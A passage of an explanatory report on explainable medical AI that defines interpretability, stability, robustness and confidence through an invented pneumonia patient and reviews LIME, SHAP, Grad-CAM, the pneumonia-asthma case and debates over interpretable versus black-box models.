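# Interpretability, stability, robustness and confidence in explainable medical AI

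## Where do the four properties come from, and what does each mean?

Medical AI systems make estimates that doctors would otherwise make themselves, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour or how likely a patient is to get worse overnight. Many are too complex for anyone to follow, and the field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to make them, or at least their outputs, understandable. Hospitals need more than that, and four properties recur in the literature. Interpretability is how far a person can follow the way a system turns inputs into an output. Stability means that the output changes little when the input changes slightly by accident. Robustness, in its narrow sense, means that the system withstands deliberate changes to the input. Confidence usually refers to a number that accompanies one output and indicates how far the user should rely on it.

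### One patient and one risk model

A 71-year-old woman, invented for this example, arrives in hospital with pneumonia. The hospital runs a risk model, a formula or program that takes in facts about a patient (age, breathing rate, blood results) and returns a prediction. Developers trained the model on the records of several thousand past patients, which means they adjusted the numbers inside it until its predictions matched what had happened to those patients as closely as they could manage.

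The model gives this woman a 24 per cent chance of needing intensive care within two days. The hospital's rule is to call a senior doctor at 20 per cent or above. The screen shows an explanation beside the number, starting from the 5 per cent average for all patients and adding nine percentage points for her lactate (a blood marker that tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen), six for her breathing rate and four for her age. This is a post-hoc explanation because a separate method produced it after training. It is also an attribution because it scores each input's influence on the output.

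Her doctor could reasonably ask four things.

Interpretability means that the doctor can follow how the model reaches its result. If the model is a short points score, she can redo the sum on paper. She can't do this for a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, so she has to trust the list on the screen as a summary.

A perturbation is a small change to a model's input, such as a slightly different laboratory reading. The laboratory measured this woman's lactate at 2.1 millimoles per litre, but a second measurement of the same sample might have read 2.0. If her predicted risk were then 23 per cent, the change would be unremarkable. If it were 11 per cent, nobody would call the senior doctor, even though the two readings differ by no more than the ordinary error of the measurement. The word also covers changes to the training data or process. For example, would her predicted risk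 still be near 24 per cent if the developers had drawn a different few thousand patients from the same hospital?

Someone could try to fool the model by altering a few entries in the record, each by too little for anyone to notice. If they wanted the number below 20, perhaps to keep a bed free, they could try different combinations of changes and keep the one that lowers the output most.

The user must judge how far to rely on the 24 per cent for this patient. The woman may take a drug that suppresses the immune system, and the training records may have included only a handful of such patients. The figure would then probably be less reliable, but it would look the same on the screen as anyone else's 24 per cent.

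Stability and robustness to tampering both limit how much a prediction changes when the data are perturbed, but they cover different perturbations. Let *f(x)* be the model's prediction on a patient's data *x*, and let *δ* be a perturbation. The model is stable if the gap |*f(x + δ)* − *f(x)*| is small for nearly all the *δ* that ordinary measurement produces. It is robust to tampering if the gap is small for every *δ* that a tamperer could make without being caught, including the worst one. A model can therefore be stable without being robust if the worst *δ* almost never arises by chance.

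Somebody with clinical knowledge has to decide which changes are small enough that they should make no difference, because mathematics cannot determine this. A woman with a lactate of 6 instead of 2.1 is much sicker, and a model that still returned 24 per cent would be failing to account for her condition.

### How the distinction arose

Medical writers took much of this vocabulary from general surveys of XAI. One influential survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), reviewed roughly 400 works and sorted many of them by what the researchers hoped to gain from an explainable model. It identified nine goals, including trustworthiness, fairness, privacy and confidence. Its table lists only fifteen works under confidence, compared with more than a hundred under "informativeness", meaning information that helps a user make a decision.

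The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describes confidence as "a generalization of robustness and stability", a phrase that later work has kept returning to, though whether confidence does generalise the other two is a separate question. The survey gives no formula or test for confidence, but it does say that stability has to come before interpretation, because nobody should trust an interpretation drawn from an unstable model. In support, it cites works of statistics, including a 1987 book on robust statistics and Bin Yu's 2013 article "Stability". The concern is therefore older than deep learning. Statisticians were already asking how much a result changes when its data change slightly.

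Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, distinguished stability from robustness in models that use measurements in sequence, such as a heart tracing. They call a model stable if small disturbances of the kind that occur in the real world, such as thermal noise in a sensor, do not mislead it. They call it robust if it can withstand disturbances that people may have created intentionally. An error of 0.1 in the woman's lactate is therefore a matter of stability if the analyser drifted, and a matter of robustness if somebody entered it deliberately.

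Motive affects which errors occur in a model's input, although the model's arithmetic is the same whether an error is accidental or deliberate. Accidental errors scatter in many directions and mostly miss the model's weak points, whereas an attacker looks for them.

Rojat and colleagues do not apply the distinction between stability and robustness very strictly. Their example of stability is a stop sign with a white sticker on it, which image models misread in an experiment. The experiment comes from a paper on physical attacks, and the sticker was designed to fool the models. Their example of robustness is noise, invisible to the eye, that other researchers added to pictures of traffic signs. The sticker example can be defended, since stickers do end up on road signs for innocent reasons, but then the same photograph can count against a model's stability or its robustness, depending on who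 put the sticker there. The survey by Rojat and colleagues also mentions a deliberate change with no hostile purpose, the counterfactual, which is the smallest change to a patient's data that would produce a chosen different prediction. For example, a doctor might ask what the lactate would have to be for the risk to fall below 20 per cent.

Rojat and colleagues explain why these properties matter by starting with accuracy, the share of cases that a model gets right and the usual measure of its quality. High accuracy does not show whether a little noise would change the output. Explanations do not show this either, because most of the methods in their survey identify which part of a signal influenced the output and cannot establish stability, robustness or confidence. An explanation is also much less useful if noise can overturn the output, because it then holds only for that exact input.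 For example, the doctor learns little from "lactate added nine points" if a reading of 2.0 would have produced a different risk for different reasons.

The four properties supplement accuracy but cannot replace it. A model that returned 24 per cent for every patient would be easy to follow, completely stable and unaffected by manipulated inputs, but useless for deciding which patients need a senior doctor.

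However thoroughly developers train a system to cope with noise, some perturbation may still mislead it. In their survey, Rojat and colleagues therefore propose that the system could compare each new prediction with those for a validation set (cases that developers hold back from training to check the model), measure how unusual it is, and attach a score. If the score fell below some threshold, the system would decline to answer.

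In *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) applied this argument to health care. They surveyed explanation methods for patient records and for signals from medical and wearable sensors. Their discussion follows the time-series survey closely, with two changes that matter in a clinic. First, they ask for similar explanations as well as similar predictions on equal or close data points, so an explanation can be unstable even when the prediction is stable. Second, they let the user decide whether to trust a prediction. The pneumonia patient's doctor, who might see no number under the earlier proposal, would see 24 per cent with a low score beside it.

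Di Martino and Delmastro give practical reasons for needing a fallback. Testing a model on outside data and checking the quality of its training data can expose many faults, but both are expensive, often prohibitively so, and an unlucky perturbation may still go undetected. Di Martino and Delmastro do not keep the distinction between accidental and intentional perturbations, and discuss stability and robustness under one heading.

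These three surveys are not independent, because Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez and Javier Del Ser worked on both the 2019 and the 2021 survey, and the health-care survey cites both. The surveys' agreement shows that a way of speaking has spread, but it is not evidence that the fallback works. Neither survey that proposes the fallback measures whether low scores identify the patients whose predictions are fragile.

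### Three meanings of "confidence"

"Confidence" is the most confusing of the four terms. Rojat and colleagues define it as the probability of an event coming true, and in the next sentence say its purpose is to quantify trust in a decision. They then quote a definition from *White, Grey, Black* (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2020), which concerns how sure users are that the system gave them correct suggestions. These are three different quantities, which describe an event, a decision and a user respectively.

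The probability of the event is about the patient. For the woman with pneumonia it is the 24 per cent.

The confidence score indicates how far the doctor should rely on the output, in this case the 24 per cent. It can be high even when the probability is middling. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of ten thousand tosses has strong evidence that the chance of heads is 50 per cent. Someone given an unfamiliar bent coin might also say 50 per cent, but only because they have no basis for a better estimate.

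User confidence is how sure the doctor feels about a prediction. She may feel certain of a bad prediction because the explanation reads well, or doubt a good one because last week's was wrong. Wanner and colleagues planned a study to test whether different kinds of explanation change a domain expert's confidence in a system, and whether that in turn changes the expert's decisions. They noted that XAI researchers generally assumed that explanations raise confidence, but few had designed ways to test this.

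People can easily confuse an event's probability with a confidence score because, for a yes-or-no answer, the second follows from the first. Suppose a model gives a patient a 24 per cent chance of needing intensive care, but the screen shows only "will not need intensive care". By the model's calculation, that label has a 76 per cent chance of being right. That figure is a reliable confidence score only if the 24 per cent was sound, and it may not be for a patient unlike nearly everyone in the training records.

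Rojat and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself. For example, of two patients with identical records, one may deteriorate and the other recover. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge. More records of patients on immune-suppressing drugs would reduce the epistemic uncertainty about this woman, but not the aleatoric uncertainty. The score that Rojat and colleagues propose targets epistemic uncertainty.

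They also suggest, less convincingly, that a model with high confidence scores should be reproducible, giving similar predictions on repeated runs over the same data. If a run means entering the same record again, an ordinary risk formula will return the same number every time, even if that number is inaccurate. Repeated runs are informative if they include training the model again, but then they test stability.

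The different meanings also serve different people. Rojat and colleagues observe that the managers of a clinic may not need to know how a system for detecting heart attacks works, and may prefer a measure of confidence that helps them judge whether using it is too risky. Such a measure describes the whole system. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues seem to mean something similar when they ask for information about the confidence of a model's "working regime", presumably the conditions under which it performs reliably. Managers cannot get this information from a score for one patient, and an average over all patients would not help the woman's doctor much.

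### Rival usages

Other researchers classify these properties differently, and those who evaluate explanations use at least three names for one idea. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, proposed twelve properties for judging an explanation, after finding that one in three papers presenting a new method evaluated it with anecdotal evidence alone. One of the twelve is continuity, which means that similar cases should receive similar explanations. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, drew on 362 publications about evaluating explanations and found that some authors call this property stability and others call it robustness. They chose "continuity" to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model. Their term covers both innocent and malicious changes, but at least one group whose scheme they compare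 keeps a version of that distinction, using "stability" for small changes and "fragility" for how an explanation holds up under attack.

Dembinsky and colleagues also set aside a related property, consistency, which is whether repeated explanations of the same case agree. Some explanation methods involve random sampling and can return two different lists for the same patient and model. Several earlier authors wanted consistency to hold across models too, so that two models fitted to the same data would have the same explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, and accurate explanations of them should then differ. They also drop confidence from their list. In the schemes they compare, confidence describes whether an explanation displays a confidence score, which they regard as useful extra information rather than a quality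 of the explanation.

In medicine, "robustness" often covers related properties too. Wang (2024), in *Making "CASES" for AI in Medicine*, explains stability as "robustness or reliability" and applies the term to both natural and adversarial noise. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, found the word used for eight concepts, ranging from missing data to deliberate attack. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (2025) keeps the older distinction by using two terms, natural robustness for resistance to natural variation in the data and adversarial robustness for resistance to manipulation.

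Usage is also inconsistent outside medicine. In *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, Rjoub, Bentahar and colleagues (2023) warn that people use these terms interchangeably when the terms mean different things. They then say that the aim of a stable system is to be robust, and that "robustness" often describes the stability of robots and other autonomous systems.

"Interpretability" has no agreed meaning. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat it as a passive trait of a model, the degree to which it makes sense to a human observer, and reserve "explainability" for anything done to clarify how a model works. Wang treats the two words as synonyms. For Dembinsky and colleagues, interpretation is the reader's act of giving meaning to an explanation they have received.

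This disagreement is partly about words, since no experiment could show that Wang's "stability" is wrong and Rojat's is right. But the words affect what a buyer learns. A hospital that reads "robust" in a product sheet cannot tell whether the developers blurred some test images, tried the model in a second hospital, or hired someone to attack it. A model could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Balendran and colleagues similarly ask that everyone involved be clear about what a model is robust against.

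### The usage from here on

Rojat's distinction between accidental and deliberate changes is worth keeping because the two require different tests. Stability here concerns small, unintended perturbations of the input or of training, which are tested by sampling realistic noise. Robustness concerns deliberate changes to the input, which are tested by searching for the most damaging one. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly on purpose to make the model err. Medical authors also use "robustness" for a model that keeps working in a new hospital, with a new scanner or on a different population. These are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data the model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Uses of this wider sense are marked in the text.

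| Property | What has it | What varies | What should stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The model | Nothing in the data; the reader may be a specialist, a nurse or a patient | Nothing; the test is whether that reader can follow the steps from input to output |
| Stability | The prediction | The input, by small accidents such as measurement error; or the training, for instance by a fresh sample of past patients | The prediction, to within a margin that clinicians choose |
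| Explanation stability | The explanation | The input, by small changes that leave the prediction almost the same | The explanation, such as the order and size of its scores |
| Robustness (narrow sense) | The prediction | The input, by deliberate alteration within stated limits | The correct prediction, even under the worst alteration |
| Robustness (wider medical sense) | The model's performance over many patients | The hospital, scanner or population | Accuracy and other measures of performance |
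| Confidence | A single output, through its score | The case, from familiar to unfamiliar | The meaning of the score: outputs with equal scores should prove right about equally often |

The table lists explanation stability separately because the reasons shown for a prediction can change even when the prediction doesn't. For example, changing the woman's lactate to 2.0 might leave her predicted risk at 24 per cent but move her age from the bottom of the list of reasons to the top.

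In this report, "confidence score" always means the number that accompanies an output. The 24 per cent is a predicted probability, and "trust" means the doctor's own confidence in the system.

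## What makes a medical model interpretable?

People can understand a model in more than one sense. A doctor may be able to redo a model's calculation without knowing where its numbers came from, and a statistician may know exactly how software fitted a model that is too long for anyone to work through. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sorted these senses into three levels of transparency, which researchers still use.

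### Three levels of transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself, even when there are too many to work through. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand its training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that training will always reach the same solution.

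Suppose the hospital used a points score for the woman with pneumonia: two points for a lactate above 2, one for fast breathing, one for an age over 65, and a printed table that converts the total into a risk. Her doctor can add up the four points at the bedside, so the score is simulatable. It is also decomposable, because every line refers to something a doctor recognises. But the score does not show where the points came from. A committee may have agreed on them, or a program may have searched through millions of combinations.

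A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a starting value, and converts the total *s* into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). For this woman the starting value might be −2.94, which corresponds to the 5 per cent average. If lactate added 0.85, breathing rate 0.55 and age 0.39, the total would be −1.15 and the risk 24 per cent. Anyone with a calculator can check this. Checking a model with 500 inputs by hand would be impractical, but each weight would still show how strongly one input is associated with the outcome, so the model would remain decomposable. Statisticians also understand how the model is fitted and can prove that the fitting reaches a single solution.

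Even a weight that is easy to read is easy to misinterpret. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

A deep network fails at all three levels. No person can work through its many layers of calculation, most of its adjustable numbers mean nothing by themselves, and researchers cannot guarantee in advance that training will succeed on a new problem. According to Lipton, it does have one advantage, which is that it can use raw readings. A linear model often needs elaborate hand-built inputs to match its accuracy, and those inputs may be harder to understand than the readings.

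Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This works partly because they define algorithmic transparency as understanding how a model gets from input to output. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it similarly and gives the example of a model that finds the most similar past case and copies its label. Lipton applies the term to training instead, and under that definition the nesting fails, because a person can work through a neural network with three adjustable numbers on paper without understanding how its training behaves.

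A model's size also matters more than its type. Lipton argues that a very long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A hospital should therefore ask about the particular model rather than assume that any decision tree is interpretable.

### How post-hoc explanations work

Most image models in hospitals meet none of these levels. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), this is why post-hoc methods dominate explanation in radiology. Three common methods are LIME and SHAP, which work on many kinds of data, and Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps for images.

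Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs no access to the inside of the model. For the woman with pneumonia, the software would proceed as follows:

1. It makes several thousand altered copies of her record, some close to the original and some far from it.
2. It runs each copy through the hospital's model and notes the predicted risk.
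3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the copy's distance from her real record and *σ* sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. It selects a handful of inputs and fits a linear model to the predictions, with close copies counting most.
5. It displays the weights of that small linear model as the explanation.

An altered copy is a text with some words missing or an image with some patches greyed out. The small model only has to match the large one's predictions near this patient, and it may be quite wrong about a healthy 30-year-old. If the large model behaves irregularly even among near neighbours, no linear model will fit well, though the software can measure and display the misfit. Later researchers changed many of the steps. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists versions that choose the copies with a genetic algorithm instead of at random, fit a decision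 tree instead of a linear model, or use a standard survival model for predictions about how long patients live. Like some other methods, LIME relies on random sampling, so it can give two different explanations for the same patient.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the average prediction, adds the patient's values one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. The size of each change can depend on the order in which the values are added, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

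Take the woman's lactate and breathing rate. With neither known, the prediction is the 5 per cent average. Suppose it is 12 per cent with only her lactate known, 9 per cent with only her breathing rate, and 20 per cent with both. The two raise the risk more together than they do separately, and the order then matters:

| Order | Lactate adds | Breathing rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 7 points (5 to 12) | 8 points (12 to 20) |
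| Breathing rate first | 11 points (9 to 20) | 4 points (5 to 9) |
| Average | 9 points | 6 points |

If her age adds four points regardless of what else is known, the doctor's screen lists nine, six and four points, which are added to the average of five to make 24.

For *M* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* runs over every set of the other inputs and *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs it is always one half. With 46 inputs there are about 70 trillion sets to consider, so software usually estimates the answer from a sample.

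Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula gives contributions that add up to the prediction, are zero for missing inputs, and never fall when a model is changed to rely more on an input. But the proof assumes a way of handling unknown inputs. A common shortcut fills them in from other patients as though the inputs were independent, which can pair a very high lactate with vital signs that seldom accompany it. The model's predictions for these improbable patients then affect the explanation. The contributions also describe the model, not the woman's body, so they don't imply that lowering her lactate would lower her risk by nine points.

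Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a grid, *Aᵏ*, showing where in the image its pattern appears. For a chosen label such as "pneumonia", Grad-CAM calculates how much the label's score would change if the value in each cell of a grid rose slightly. It averages these values over each grid to get the grid's weight, *αₖ*. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results together, and sets negative totals to zero, which is written as ReLU(Σ *αₖAᵏ*). Finally, it stretches the result over the image as a heatmap.

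The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe have grids of only 14 by 14 cells. On a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell would cover 2.5 centimetres, more than the width of many lung nodules. Durak and colleagues cite a test on mammograms in which the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the expert-marked lesion only 41 per cent of the time. When the point fell outside the lesion, the test could not distinguish a bad map from a model that was using something other than the lesion.

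LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM measure different things, so two of them can explain the same prediction differently even when both are calculated correctly. LIME estimates how the prediction changes for inputs close to the patient's. SHAP divides the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction among the input features. Grad-CAM locates the image regions that support a label.

### Measuring interpretability

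An explanation can be easy to understand but misrepresent the model. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) therefore divides explainability into interpretability, which is how well a person can understand the explanation, and fidelity, also called faithfulness. Interpretability consists of clarity (a single rationale, similar for similar cases) and parsimony (a compact form). Fidelity consists of completeness (enough information to compute the output) and soundness (being true to the model). This definition of clarity includes explanation stability, which other researchers measure separately.

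The three-item list on the doctor's screen is parsimonious but incomplete, because nobody could use it to compute the next patient's risk. Its soundness also needs testing. A points score is automatically complete and sound because the explanation is the model. Markus and colleagues found measures of soundness for attributions but none of completeness. They found no established measures for explanations that point to similar past patients.

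The simplest way to measure interpretability is to count something, such as the inputs with non-zero weights, the rules, the levels of a tree, or the arithmetic operations in one prediction. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) considers such sparsity a useful measure for structured data because people can hold only about five to nine items in mind at once. Counts work well for comparing two versions of the same kind of model, but are much less useful for deciding whether ten rules are easier to follow than ten weights. For this reason, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) declined to rank the sixteen kinds of interpretable model they tested in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* by interpretability.

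Researchers can also test how well people understand a model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey in which people answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and the share of correct answers measured simulatability. They also answered questions about how the formula would behave as one variable moved within a range, which measured decomposability. A hospital could run a similar survey with its own nurses and a few invented patients. Good results would show that the nurses can operate the model, but not that they would notice a medically absurd weight in it.

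Expert judgement is better suited to that. Markus and colleagues report that experiments with the intended users give the strongest evidence, although they are slow and expensive and the results depend on who takes part. Experts can also mislead researchers, because they tend to approve of explanations that match their own reasoning. Durak and colleagues call this match plausibility and contrast it with faithfulness. If a heatmap covers the tumour but the network relied on a mark left by the scanner, a radiologist cannot tell this from the map. Formal checks are rare. Durak and colleagues cite a review of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology, of which 179 included explanations and only one formally measured their quality.

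### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known medical argument for readable models comes from a project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe and revisit. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.)

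Another team member's method produced a list of readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than those without it. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there greatly reduced their risk. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that was keeping them alive.

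The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell which other patterns needed removing. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, for example, the networks might have learned a similar pattern about them. They chose logistic regression, in which anyone could find the asthma weight and change it.

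Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model, a generalised additive model, to records of 14,199 patients from the project. This kind of model adds up one curve per input, and theirs also included terms for ten pairs of inputs: *s* = *β₀* + Σ*fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ*fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*). A doctor can see from each curve where the risk rises. The asthma effect appeared again. The model also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which Caruana and colleagues suspected had the same cause. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve led them to discover that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as zero.

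Experts can correct such a model by deleting or redrawing a curve. They can do this because the model is decomposable. It is not simulatable, since its 56 terms are too many to work through at the bedside.

The case has limits. The chart displayed the asthma effect, but a person had to know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia, and the researchers only suspected that the chest pain effect was misleading. A readable model also shows only the patterns it has learned. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract about the same work, notes that the 1990s rules had not covered chest pain or heart disease, so nobody recognised those problems until the newer model revealed them. Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the repair worked, because patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set. A corrected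 model would probably look slightly worse on them.

### The dispute over black boxes

Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes work instead of explaining black boxes. If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, a hospital could use the explanation and discard the black box. If the black box is still needed, its explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and users seldom know which. An explanation can also reproduce the black box's outputs while misrepresenting how they were produced. In Rudin's example, a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model could imitate its predictions fairly well using race, which the first model does not use.

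Heatmaps also don't show how a network uses the region they highlight. Rudin gives an example in which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. Durak and colleagues describe an experiment in which several popular methods kept producing similar heatmaps after a network's learned parameters were scrambled, so the heatmaps can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

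Rudin also considers information that the model lacks, such as an immune-suppressing drug that the woman's doctor knows she takes. The doctor can see that a points score gives the drug no points and can adjust for it, but cannot tell whether a black box's 24 per cent already reflects the drug through some other input.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to create trust, provide transparency or reduce bias in doctors' decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation, inside and outside the hospital where a model was developed, and oppose making explainability a condition of clinical use. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues (2021) also caution against requiring explanations of black boxes. They call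 what users gain from these explanations "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec, *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*).

Part of the case for post-hoc methods is that they have exposed faults in classifiers that seemed accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. Accuracy on held-out data would not expose a model's reliance on the ID number, but a list of its influential inputs would. Such a list would probably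 also have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk in the 1990s neural networks.

Lipton adds that doctors explain their decisions after the fact, and nobody can inspect the process in their brains. Such explanations are still useful, but Lipton warns that developers may end up optimising for ones that merely sound convincing. Insisting on transparency could also sacrifice predictive power that would have helped patients.

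Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate explanations used to audit a model from explanations used to treat a patient. A developer auditing a model can look at hundreds of explanations, form a suspicion, and confirm it by changing the data and retraining, so it does little harm if a tenth of the explanations are wrong. A doctor with one patient can't run that check and doesn't know whether the explanation for that patient is wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues criticize the doctor's use of explanations, while LIME's successes come from the developer's. Durak and colleagues similarly consider post-hoc methods crucial for auditing the black boxes already in use, but see a strong argument for an interpretable model wherever one performs about as well.

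How often there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an empirical question. Rudin calls it a myth for structured data with meaningful inputs, and recalls a project on failures in New York's electricity grid in which the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. The results of Caruana and colleagues are consistent with her view. Their second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using nearly 4,000 inputs.

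| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models performed almost as well as the opaque ones. The table omits neural networks, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data and so would have roughly matched the best additive model. The comparison is also more than ten years old and covers only two tasks.

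Newer work covers far more data but does not test the trade-off directly. Billa and colleagues ran their sixteen methods on 216 datasets from many fields. Descendants of Caruana's additive model were among the best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at choosing between two classes, as in predicting whether a patient will need intensive care, and a dataset's characteristics gave little help in choosing a method. The comparison included no opaque models, although Billa and colleagues cite a study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off.

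The case for interpretable models is weaker for images. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image analysis, and argues only that developers can build some forms of interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy. A hospital working with patient records is better placed, because it can fit both an additive model and an opaque one to its own data and measure the difference in accuracy before deciding whether the opaque model is worth using.

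## Why can an interpretable model still be unstable?

A doctor who can follow every step of a model's calculation knows how the patient's data led to the predicted risk, but not what the risk would have been if a blood result had been slightly different or if the developers had trained the model on other patients. Either change can alter the prediction substantially, even when the model is short and simple.

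### Small changes in the input

One way to measure stability is to ask how far the prediction moves per unit of change in the input. For a model *f* and a patient with data *x*, the local sensitivity is

*L*(*x*) = max |*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*)| / |*δ*|,

where *δ* runs over every non-zero change up to some small limit. The value is local because it can differ from patient to patient. If the inputs have different units, somebody has to put them on a common scale first, for instance by dividing each one by its usual measurement error.

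Suppose the hospital tests two pneumonia models that use only the patient's lactate. One is a decision tree with a single split, which assigns a risk of 8 per cent to patients with a lactate of 2.0 millimoles per litre or less and 31 per cent to everyone else. The other is a logistic regression with a weight of 0.9 per millimole, and it also gives a risk of 8 per cent at a lactate of 1.9.

When the lactate reading goes from 1.9 to 2.1, the tree's prediction rises from 8 to 31 per cent. In the logistic regression, a risk of 8 per cent corresponds to a total of ln(0.08/0.92) = −2.44 before conversion to a probability. The extra 0.2 of lactate adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which raises the total to −2.26 and the risk to about 9.4 per cent.

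Although the tree is easier to read than the logistic regression, its prediction changes by 115 points per millimole over that gap, compared with about 7 for the regression. The tree's rate has no upper limit, because its predictions still differ by 23 points when the readings on either side of the split are closer together, such as 1.99 and 2.01.

A logistic regression is not automatically stable either, because its weights can be arbitrarily large without making it harder to read. Its slope at a predicted risk *p* is the weight times *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most a quarter of the weight. With a weight of 0.9 for lactate, the risk rises by at most 22.5 percentage points per millimole. With a weight of 50, the same 0.2 millimole increase in lactate would raise the risk from 8 per cent to more than 99.

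For most patients, a small change in lactate doesn't alter the tree's prediction. Someone with a lactate of 3.0 gets 31 per cent whether the next reading is 2.8 or 3.2. Only patients near the split get unstable predictions, whereas the logistic regression's predictions shift slightly for everyone. Points scores, like trees, change only at cut-offs. The score described earlier gave the woman with pneumonia two of her four points for a lactate above 2, and she would lose both if the laboratory reported 2.0.

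A decision rule creates a similar jump even when the model is smooth. The hospital calls a senior doctor when the predicted risk reaches 20 per cent, so predictions of 19.9 and 20.1 per cent lead to different care. Near that threshold, the logistic regression's predicted risk rises by about 14 percentage points per millimole of lactate, so an error of 0.1 millimoles can change the decision only for patients with a predicted risk between about 18.6 and 21.4 per cent.

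### Realistic measurement errors

The jump at 2.0 matters more if many patients have readings near it. *Capillary and venous lactate measurements with a handheld device* compared two analysers in 160 emergency patients. On the hospital's blood-gas analyser, 128 patients had readings at or below 2.0 millimoles per litre, but only 48 did on the handheld device, which was also tested with venous blood. If the hospital used the one-split tree, switching to the handheld device would raise the tree's prediction from 8 to 31 per cent for at least 80 of the 160 patients.

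Most of this difference was bias rather than random scatter, since the handheld device read 0.9 higher on average. An extra 0.9 would also affect the logistic regression, doubling a predicted risk of 8 per cent to about 16. The size of the error can also depend on the reading. *Arterial versus venous lactate*, a study of children in a London intensive care unit, found that arterial and venous samples agreed closely up to 2 millimoles per litre, but agreed less as levels rose above that.

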